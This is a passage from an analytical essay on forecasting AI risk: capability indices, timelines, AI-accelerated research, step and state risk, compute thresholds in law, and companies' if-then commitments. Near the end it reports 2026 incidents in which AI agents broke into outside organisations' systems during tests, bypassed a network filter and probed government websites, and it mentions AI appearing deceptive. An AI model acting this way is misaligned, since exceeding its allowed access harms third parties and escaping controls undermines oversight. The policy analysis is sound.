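The revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. If the Automated Coder arrived when revenue was 30 times higher (an invented figure), the best models would need another 22 points, which would take about 18 months. The forecasters doubt that revenue can keep growing tenfold a year, and their median estimates put current growth at 5 to 7 times a year. Revenue also depends on things besides capability, such as how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

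Each forecaster weights the three anchors, giving uplift the most weight, and the model mixes the results into one distribution. All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but concede they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

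Their dates moved a long way within a year:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The move in April came partly from measured progress, since the horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change in judgment removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

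Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. They leave out government intervention and deliberate slowdowns such as the training pauses of 2026, so anyone who expects more of these should expect later dates.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Dividing distance by rate assumes that the rate stays constant. It won't if AI helps to build better AI, because progress per year then becomes g(x), which depends on the level x already reached, instead of a constant g. The forecaster has to add up the time each stretch takes at its own rate. Suppose the threshold is again 3 OOMs away, this time in effective compute, and progress starts at 0.70 OOMs a year and becomes 50% faster after each OOM. The first OOM takes 1.4 years, the second just under 1, and the third, which is the most dangerous, about 0.6, so the whole distance takes 3 years instead of 4.3.

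The best evidence that this has begun is METR's November 2026 report that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. According to Infobae, METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. This counts against the rule proposed by Whitfill and colleagues, that horizons grow faster only when compute does. But they had anticipated the problem, saying that their model, which treats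 compute for experiments as the only limit on research, holds only until AI labour makes progress self-reinforcing.

The AI Futures forecasters had not expected AI to speed up research this much so soon. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's report to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

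All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that milestone, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods agree only loosely. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, the median was February 2027. Extrapolating from what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Adding a second condition to the simulations, that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May, made the dates later again. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a blog post on these forecasts, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% and notes that small differences in acceleration can move the date greatly.

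Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot check the 80% figure that the 1.7 depends on. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

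Forecasters also have to choose a rate of progress that matches the kind of work the harm requires. Hacking gives quick feedback, so the rate of progress on benchmarks might be reasonable for a hacking threshold. If the harm requires months of messy work with no clear score, the slower rate that Naam found in real research is the better one to divide by, and the date could be years later.

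## How much uncertainty about timelines does indexing remove?

An indexed forecast avoids disagreement about timelines only if the harm at a given level does not depend on when the world reaches that level. If so, a forecaster who knows that models have reached level x should give the same estimate whether they reached it in 2028 or 2036.

Let H be the harm and T the arrival date. A standard identity splits the variance of H, its average squared distance from its mean, into two parts:

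Var(H) = E[Var(H|T)] + Var(E[H|T])

E[Var(H|T)] is the uncertainty about harm that would remain, on average, after the forecaster learned the arrival date. Var(E[H|T]) is the uncertainty due to timing, measured by how much the expected harm varies with the arrival date.

Take the finance ministry that sees a 40% chance of level 2 by 2030, and expects damage of $10 billion a year at level 2 and $1 billion at level 1. Suppose these damage estimates have standard deviations of $5 billion and $0.5 billion. The variance of the damage in 2030 is then about 29.6, in squared billions of dollars. About two-thirds of that (19.4) comes from not knowing whether level 2 will have arrived.

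The ministry could instead ask about the damage in a year at level 2. If it expects $10 billion no matter when level 2 arrives, Var(E[H|T]) is zero, and only the $5 billion standard deviation remains. If the expected damage depends on the arrival date, some of the uncertainty about timing remains too.

### One-off risks and accumulating risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished step risks from state risks. People incur a step risk once, when the world moves from one state to another, such as when someone switches on the first AI far more intelligent than humans. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given state, so it accumulates with time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year to happen.

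Suppose two forecasters agree that crossing some threshold carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would follow immediately. One gives a 90% chance that AI crosses the threshold by 2040, and the other gives 30%, so their forecasts of catastrophe by 2040 are 9% and 3%. Indexing the forecasts to the threshold removes this difference, because both are then 10%.

Indexing removes much less of each forecaster's own uncertainty. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is 0.0819 when p is 9%. Timing contributes only 0.0009, or about 1% of the variance. For the forecaster who gives 3%, timing contributes about 7%. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether a 10% risk will materialize, which knowing the date would not settle.

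The date is irrelevant only if the step risk also stays at 10%. If safety research reduced that risk by a tenth every year, a crossing ten years later would carry a risk of 3.5%. The two forecasters would then expect different risks at the crossing because they expect it at different times.

With a state risk, the date can matter even if the danger at each level never changes. Suppose, using the biosecurity experts' median figures, that the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3% until AI matches top virologists and 1.5% after it crosses that threshold, and that both rates stay constant. If AI crosses after k years, the risk over the next ten years is

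1 − 0.997^k × 0.985^(10 − k)

| When AI crosses the threshold | Risk over the next ten years | Risk over the five years after crossing |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| After six years | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Never | 3.0% | Does not apply |

A risk estimate that counts from the crossing doesn't depend on the crossing date. But a health ministry planning for the next ten years has to count from today, so it still needs a probability for each crossing date. If it considered the three cases in the table equally likely, it would estimate its ten-year risk at 7.8%.

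Climate scientists make a similar distinction. The warming level alone is enough to project many effects, such as heatwaves, but the IPCC treats sea-level rise as dependent on time as well. Oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that the sea would be higher after a century at 2°C than when the world first reached it. A projection of any AI harm that accumulates in this way has to include how long the world spends at each level of compute or capability.

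### Faster progress and cumulative risk

The time spent at each level depends on how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is then

total hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard at that level, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. Dividing by the speed gives the time spent at each level. The probability of survival is e raised to the power of minus the total hazard.

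The formula depends on the speed of progress but not on the date. If the annual hazard at some level is 1.5%, the risk of passing through that level is 3.0% if it takes two years and 8.7% if it takes six. In this model, faster progress is therefore safer, and stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because even a 1.5% annual risk accumulates to 78% over a century and approaches certainty after that.

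The epidemic example seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result because the two calculations cover different periods. In the epidemic example, an earlier crossing raised the risk over ten years, which is long enough to include more time at the dangerous level but may be too short to include any safer level that follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count risk over the whole future, so faster progress also brings the safer levels forward. If no safer levels exist, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

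Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the simple model gives no reason to expect safer levels, so they add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their own future more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard can then rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is itself dangerous. In the abstract of a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

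Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a serious argument against assuming that slower is always safer, but it applies to technology as a whole. Their technology level A includes vaccines and disease detection as well as the means of making pathogens, and they assume that all of these speed up together. An index of AI capability includes only some of these technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. The planner in their model can also change policy the moment technology changes, which real governments cannot do.

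In one example, acceleration is disastrous because safety follows a fixed timetable. The hazard in year t is A × (1 + t)⁻², where A is the level of technology and the second factor represents protections that improve every year regardless of how fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. Technology passes through the same levels in both cases, but in the faster one it reaches them earlier, when protections are weaker.

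Developing a technology sooner doesn't change the total step risk if each step carries a fixed risk, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, regardless of how many other experiments are under way. The total rises if developers take less care when they hurry.

### Defences, laws and the spread of models

Protections against AI misuse lie between the two extremes, since some improve along with AI and others take people years of work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that societies typically adapt to the risks of a new technology over time, and argues for planning this adaptation instead of relying only on limits to what AI can do. Its framework covers avoiding harmful use, defending against the first harms and remedying the later ones. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* applies this framework to AI-written scam emails. For example, police could deter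 the scammers, email companies could filter their messages, and banks could refund the victims. These measures would reduce the damage without changing the model's benchmark scores.

Ana and Ben agree that AI at level 2 does $10 billion of damage a year, but Ana expects it in 2028 and Ben in 2036. If the $10 billion is right for 2028, and defences would reduce the damage by 10% a year after that even if AI did not advance, Ben should expect only $4.3 billion in 2036. For someone who thought the two dates equally likely, the timing term in the variance formula would be about 8.1, compared with zero if defences never changed.

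Defences that improve only when AI improves do not cause this problem, because the harm curve already includes their effect. If security companies use each new model to repair software before criminals can use the model, the damage at level 2 already reflects those repairs. But defenders may need time to put the tools into use. For example, a hospital with ten-year-old equipment does not become secure as soon as a model can find the equipment's flaws.

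In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer", the gap between the first models with a dangerous ability and the wide availability of models that match them. Since any given ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, restricting it indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls. Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare, for instance by training critical infrastructure operators, screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

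The buffer may be short. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. Toner describes a longer gap, writing that work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end laptop after only a couple of years. Four months may be the relevant figure for a criminal group that can rent powerful computers, and two years for someone working alone at home.

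In the epidemic example, suppose the annual risk stays at 0.3% until an open model matches the virologists. Over the five years after a closed model first matches them, the total risk is 7.3% if an open model does so at the same time, 6.9% if it follows four months later, and 5.0% if it follows two years later. A constant gap would not make the harm depend on when the closed model arrives. The date matters if the gap changes over the years, or if defenders can achieve more in four months of 2032 than in four months of 2026.

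Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models or by learning sooner which abilities are coming. Indexed projections could help them learn sooner, if defenders can use them to work out what to prepare for before a model exists. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. The laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests that the danger was less immediate than she feared. Such an early warning still gives defenders more time, though they do some of the preparation before they need it.

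She also warns that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats might arrive within a few years of one another, or there might be no buffer because someone discovers how to make models already in wide use much better at hacking.

Legislation is even slower. California's legislature passed SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, in September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the best models' time horizon would double eight times in that time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* uses this delay to question whether governments could pass stricter rules in the one or two years that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects before very powerful AI arrives. Legislators might act faster after a disaster, but a harm curve that assumes a particular law is in force applies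 only to arrival dates after the law takes effect.

### What a year of safety research is worth

Several papers from late 2026 combine state risk, step risk and safety research in one model of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety knowledge S grows at a constant rate over time if developers devote a fixed share of their effort to it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures S so that adding log 2 to it halves every later hazard. The hazard at any moment can be written as

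hazard = e^(−S) × [h(F) + k(F) × v]

where F is the level of capability, v is the speed at which it rises, h(F) is the state risk per month and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. AI takes 1/v months to gain one unit, so the hazard for that unit is

hazard per unit of capability = e^(−S) × [h(F)/v + k(F)]

A harm curve based on F alone would contain only h and k, but the state risk also depends on the speed v. The state risk and the step risk both depend on S, and therefore on how much safety research has been done by the time AI reaches a given level. If S grows with calendar time, the arrival date matters even for a pure step risk.

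In the baseline version of the model, a takeoff (a period of very rapid AI progress) at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. State and step risk contribute equally to the hazard, and three-quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months. A year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. An extra year of research before the takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 39%, even though AI would pass through the same levels.

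Slowing the takeoff itself has a less certain effect. At half speed, the state risk would double, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5% if researchers learned nothing in the extra months. To return the chance to 75%, they would have to cut the average hazard by a third, which would take a little under five months of research at the rate the model assumes. A complete pause would stop the step risk, but the state risk would continue at the level already reached and decline only as safety knowledge grew.

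These percentages are not independent evidence about the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same equations and the same 75%. That 75% covers only the takeoff period, as does a figure from the AI Futures Project. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* sets the productivity of safety research to fit a risk judgement, not a measurement. The equations are more useful than the numbers because they show what a forecaster must specify besides the level of AI.

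Safety research may not progress at a constant rate either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Once they can test it directly and use it in their work, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as they run out of easier problems. If he is right, studying a finished system for a few months before releasing it could reduce the risk more than several years of delay before it is built. Progress on safety would then depend more on the time since AI reached that level than on the calendar date.

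Bostrom's pattern is also an assumption, and it requires developers to hold back a finished system while competitors catch up. He warns that a badly designed pause on AI development could make things worse. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be explosive, and society would have had less experience with weaker systems.

Later arrival also leaves more time for catastrophes unrelated to AI, so a forecaster who counts every catastrophe in H has another reason to care about the arrival date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that delay could reduce the step risk from superintelligence while adding state risk from other sources. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. If another year of research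 would raise the chance of a safe transition from 90% to 91%, a background risk of 0.1% a year would not justify hurrying. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considered these background risks low compared with the step risk from AI.

### One forecaster's risk by arrival date

Forecasters often give a probability of catastrophe and a date for AGI, but rarely explain how one depends on the other. Lifland (2022) tried to do so in *Forecasting thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by giving a risk of existential catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive.

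| Arrival of AGI | Risk if AGI arrives then | Probability that it arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a total risk of 50.45%. Changing the arrival dates barely affects this total. Doubling the 37% chance of arrival before 2040, and scaling down the later periods to match, would raise it only to about 54%. But the same change would double the forecast risk from AGI that arrives before 2040, from 21% to 42%. In the variance formula, the arrival date accounts for only about 1% of Lifland's uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen.

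His reasons explain why the risk falls so slowly. Of his 50% chance of success, 10 points came from worlds where making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, so extra time would matter little. Another 20 came from worlds where researchers succeed mainly through hard technical work, which is where he thought extra time would help most. The last 20 depended on governments and companies coordinating to slow down. He was unsure whether this would be more likely if AI arrived later, because the companies leading a later race might care less about safety.

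Like the biosecurity experts' estimates, the table shows what to expect if we learn that a condition holds, which may differ from what would happen if someone caused it. For example, a government that delayed AGI by five years would not change all the other differences between a world that builds it early and one that builds it late. Lifland's numbers are also one person's judgement, and he called them exploratory.

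His views on timing have since changed far more than the table's total risk would if he updated the dates. In 2022 he gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030, but by November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. These milestones differ, but even if he now put all his probability on 2025 to 2030, the total risk from the old table would be 60%, less than 10 points above the original.

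The 75% for a full-speed takeoff is higher, partly because it assumes that nobody slows down. If the 20 points of success that Lifland attributed to coordination all became catastrophes, his original 50% would be 70%. The estimates differ more in how much extra time reduces risk. Lifland's risk estimate fell by 20 points between arrival before 2025 and arrival after 2060, while the 2026 model implies a fall of 36 points from one extra year of safety research before takeoff. Forecasters who accept Lifland's table can therefore leave out the date with little loss of accuracy, but under the 2026 model they would have to account for a delay of even a few months.

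## How do laws and company policies use thresholds in place of dates?

A company could promise to secure its models by 2028, or once a model has a specified dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky argued for the second kind of promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". Whoever makes one also agrees to delay development or release if the safeguards aren't ready.

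Karnofsky's main example of a threshold is the ability to advise someone so well that they would have a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't meet both requirements should neither release nor keep the model.

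People who disagree about timelines can both accept such a rule. Ana, who expects level 2 in 2028, would expect the rule to produce strong safeguards soon. Ben, who expects level 2 in 2036, would expect it to require little spending beyond testing until then. They would still disagree about when to prepare. If good enough security takes two years to build, Ana wants the work to start in 2026 and Ben can wait until 2034. Although the rule needs no date, companies need one for budgeting, and Karnofsky expects them to forecast when their models will reach X so that they can plan for it.

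He thinks if-then commitments suit a small number of large catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents. In the cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues, for example, most of the extra damage comes from crimes such as phishing, which weaker models already help with. A rule that takes effect when a model can take over a corporate network would come too late for those crimes.

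### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues derive the capability threshold from a tolerable level of risk, using a risk model that traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The same risk model can help identify which safeguards would bring the risk back below that level.

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected can serve as a crude risk model. Their panel put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A government willing to tolerate a 1% risk could draw straight lines between these points and set its capability threshold at a success rate of about 38%. If the true risks were twice the panel's estimates, the right threshold would be 15%. An error of a factor of two is small for forecasts like these, which is a good reason to let the risk threshold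 inform the capability threshold but not determine it, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

Even a rough limit on risk puts different dangers in the same unit, so a company is less likely to accidentally accept far more expected deaths from one danger than from another. It also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely it was to do so, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

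Other industries often use two limits instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission, online edition) sets the European rule, and *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) sets California's. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gave New York's RAISE Act its present form. The American *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is no longer in force.

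| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attackers | The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, without a new law |
| US order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government before development, report who holds the weights, how they protect them and what safety testers found | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
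| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days. Larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | A state department recommends changes every year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | A state office reports every year from 2028 and may recommend changes |

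The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A company can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

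The definition in California and New York depends on the number of operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no presumption for developers to rebut. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York dropped a second test, a training cost above $100 million, to match California. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

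If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the leading developer takes only about 17 months to go from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the American one of 10^26. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 is already above both.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would, they expected, cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. The forecast period has two years left, and outsiders will find the forecast hard to check without compute figures for closed models.

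The legislators' stated aim is to follow the most advanced models. The European Commission says in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out these models. This aim is a reason to raise the threshold over time, even though the compute needed for any given dangerous ability is falling. California's legislature recognised this problem in SB 53, noting that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too and that the state may then need another law.

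Both state laws leave capability thresholds to the larger developers, who must define, publish and follow their own. The laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition quantifies severity but describes probability only as "material", so it doesn't fully specify a risk threshold.

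The federal government has moved away from threshold-based triggers. A June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release and prohibits any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had suggested 90 days.

### The companies' own thresholds

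Anterola and colleagues cite a December 2025 METR review of twelve companies' safety policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. The table summarises the thresholds of three leading companies as they stood in July 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
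| Biological and chemical weapons | One threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons | "High" for roughly Anthropic's lower level, "Critical" above it | A first level roughly equal to Anthropic's lower one |
| Cyberattacks | None | "High" if a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws. "Critical" if it can do so against many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
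| Automated AI research | AI progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

Anthropic previously described a cyber threshold but said the exact level was not yet clear. It dropped the cyber category in February 2026 without specifying that level, though it still tests its models' hacking skills.

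A threshold works only if the company tests often enough to notice when a model crosses it. Early policies tied the tests to effective compute. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after every twofold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander reported, these intervals are about seven months, three and a half months, and nine months. If progress speeds up, the tests become more frequent without a change to the policy. But a company has to estimate its effective compute, and the estimate can miss abilities added by fine-tuning, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind also scheduled tests every three months.

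### A threshold for speed

Automated AI research could bring every other danger sooner and leave less time for defence, though it doesn't lead to one particular harm. All three companies define the threshold for it by how fast AI improves. Speed is a change in level divided by time, so this threshold still depends on calendar time, and OpenAI's version names a baseline year.

The versions are easier to compare as months of extra progress. A year at Anthropic's doubled rate produces two years' worth of progress, or 12 months more than usual. If "several months" in OpenAI's version means three, then three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, which is also 12 months more than usual. Anterola and colleagues propose the second version as a minimum for all companies, because it takes more advanced AI to set it off:

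speed-up = (points gained / time taken) / baseline points per year

A company crosses the threshold if the speed-up is at least 5, measured over at least three months, and AI caused it. The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index or a similar measure. The baseline has to stay fixed because a steady acceleration might never show up against a baseline that rose with each year's progress.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, up from Claude Opus 4.5's 145 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the 16.4 points a year gained between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crossing the threshold would have taken a fivefold speed-up, which means a score of 175 for Mythos Preview.

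Anthropic's own threshold, a twofold acceleration, is much closer. METR's November 2026 estimate of the company's acceleration is 1.9 times, but the range around it extends well above 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

The proposed minimum would never catch a company whose models improved four times faster than the baseline, even though that company would gain three extra years of progress every year. A company could also avoid crossing the minimum by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had scored 175, releasing it two months later would have cut the measured speed-up from 5 to about 3.5. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that outside auditors may need to see models before release. The measurement is also backward-looking, because it covers the progress made before the newest model was available to help with research.

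The index also can't show whether a speed-up came from AI or from more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause. This is reasonable if defences improve with time.

### The record in 2026

OpenAI's cyber thresholds affected how it developed and released GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking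 requests.

Reaching the highest level therefore changed who could use Astra's hacking skills but did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI's first framework sounded stricter, but it might also have allowed the release if the company had judged the restrictions effective enough. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay quotes the framework as letting OpenAI release only models that scored "medium" or below, and keep developing only those that scored "high" or below. Both limits applied to a model's score after safeguards.

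Anthropic changed what it would do when a model reached a threshold. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development and release as needed to keep its safeguards adequate. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Karnofsky had suggested a narrower exception, for when a developer without similar commitments was close to building a more capable model. Under Anthropic's version, a close race could be enough to prevent a pause even if all the companies in it were careful.

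Several of the best-known pauses of 2026 followed incidents rather than the crossing of capability thresholds. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

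The restrictions on Astra in early August are the clearest case of a capability threshold triggering a pause. An incident shows what a model did when its controls failed, and a company can respond to it without agreeing on any scale of ability. But the response comes only after something has gone wrong, which is what if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

### Moving the threshold, or reaching it too soon

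The main objection to thresholds is that a company can rewrite one that becomes inconvenient. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't prohibit weakening a threshold. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company weakens its rules, the others come under pressure to follow, and they propose common minimum thresholds partly for this reason.

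*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that companies should act as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago. A commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. According to the post, AI has now met or nearly met all such conditions, so companies should pause and work out what safeguards they need.

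The argument is a useful check on thresholds that keep moving, but nobody signed the 2020 list, and its author chose the items knowing what had happened after 2020. Some old thresholds also deserve revision. A rule triggered when a model matched top virologists on a test would have taken effect in April 2025, but the later trial with 153 novices found no clear advantage from that model. A company that replaced the test with a laboratory trial would be learning from evidence. Such a change is easier to trust if the company makes it before it knows how its next model will score.

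The other half of the objection is that a model may cross the threshold before the safeguards exist. Karnofsky's reply is to leave a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. The buffer has to cover the time between tests as well as the time needed to prepare:

buffer = progress per year × (years between tests + years to prepare)

Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), and the testing interval and preparation together take a year. If horizons double every four months, the company has to act when they reach 21 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until they reach 51 hours. A company that underestimates the pace of progress will therefore set its buffer too narrow, even if it is right about where the danger begins.

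Early warning tests are meant to detect when a model enters the buffer. Karnofsky describes a range of them, from laboratory trials with harmless substitutes to simple sets of questions. The simpler tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably can't do the task. Once a model passes, the tests are no longer evidence that it lacks the ability. By 2026 the leading models had saturated one widely used set of questions about biological threats.

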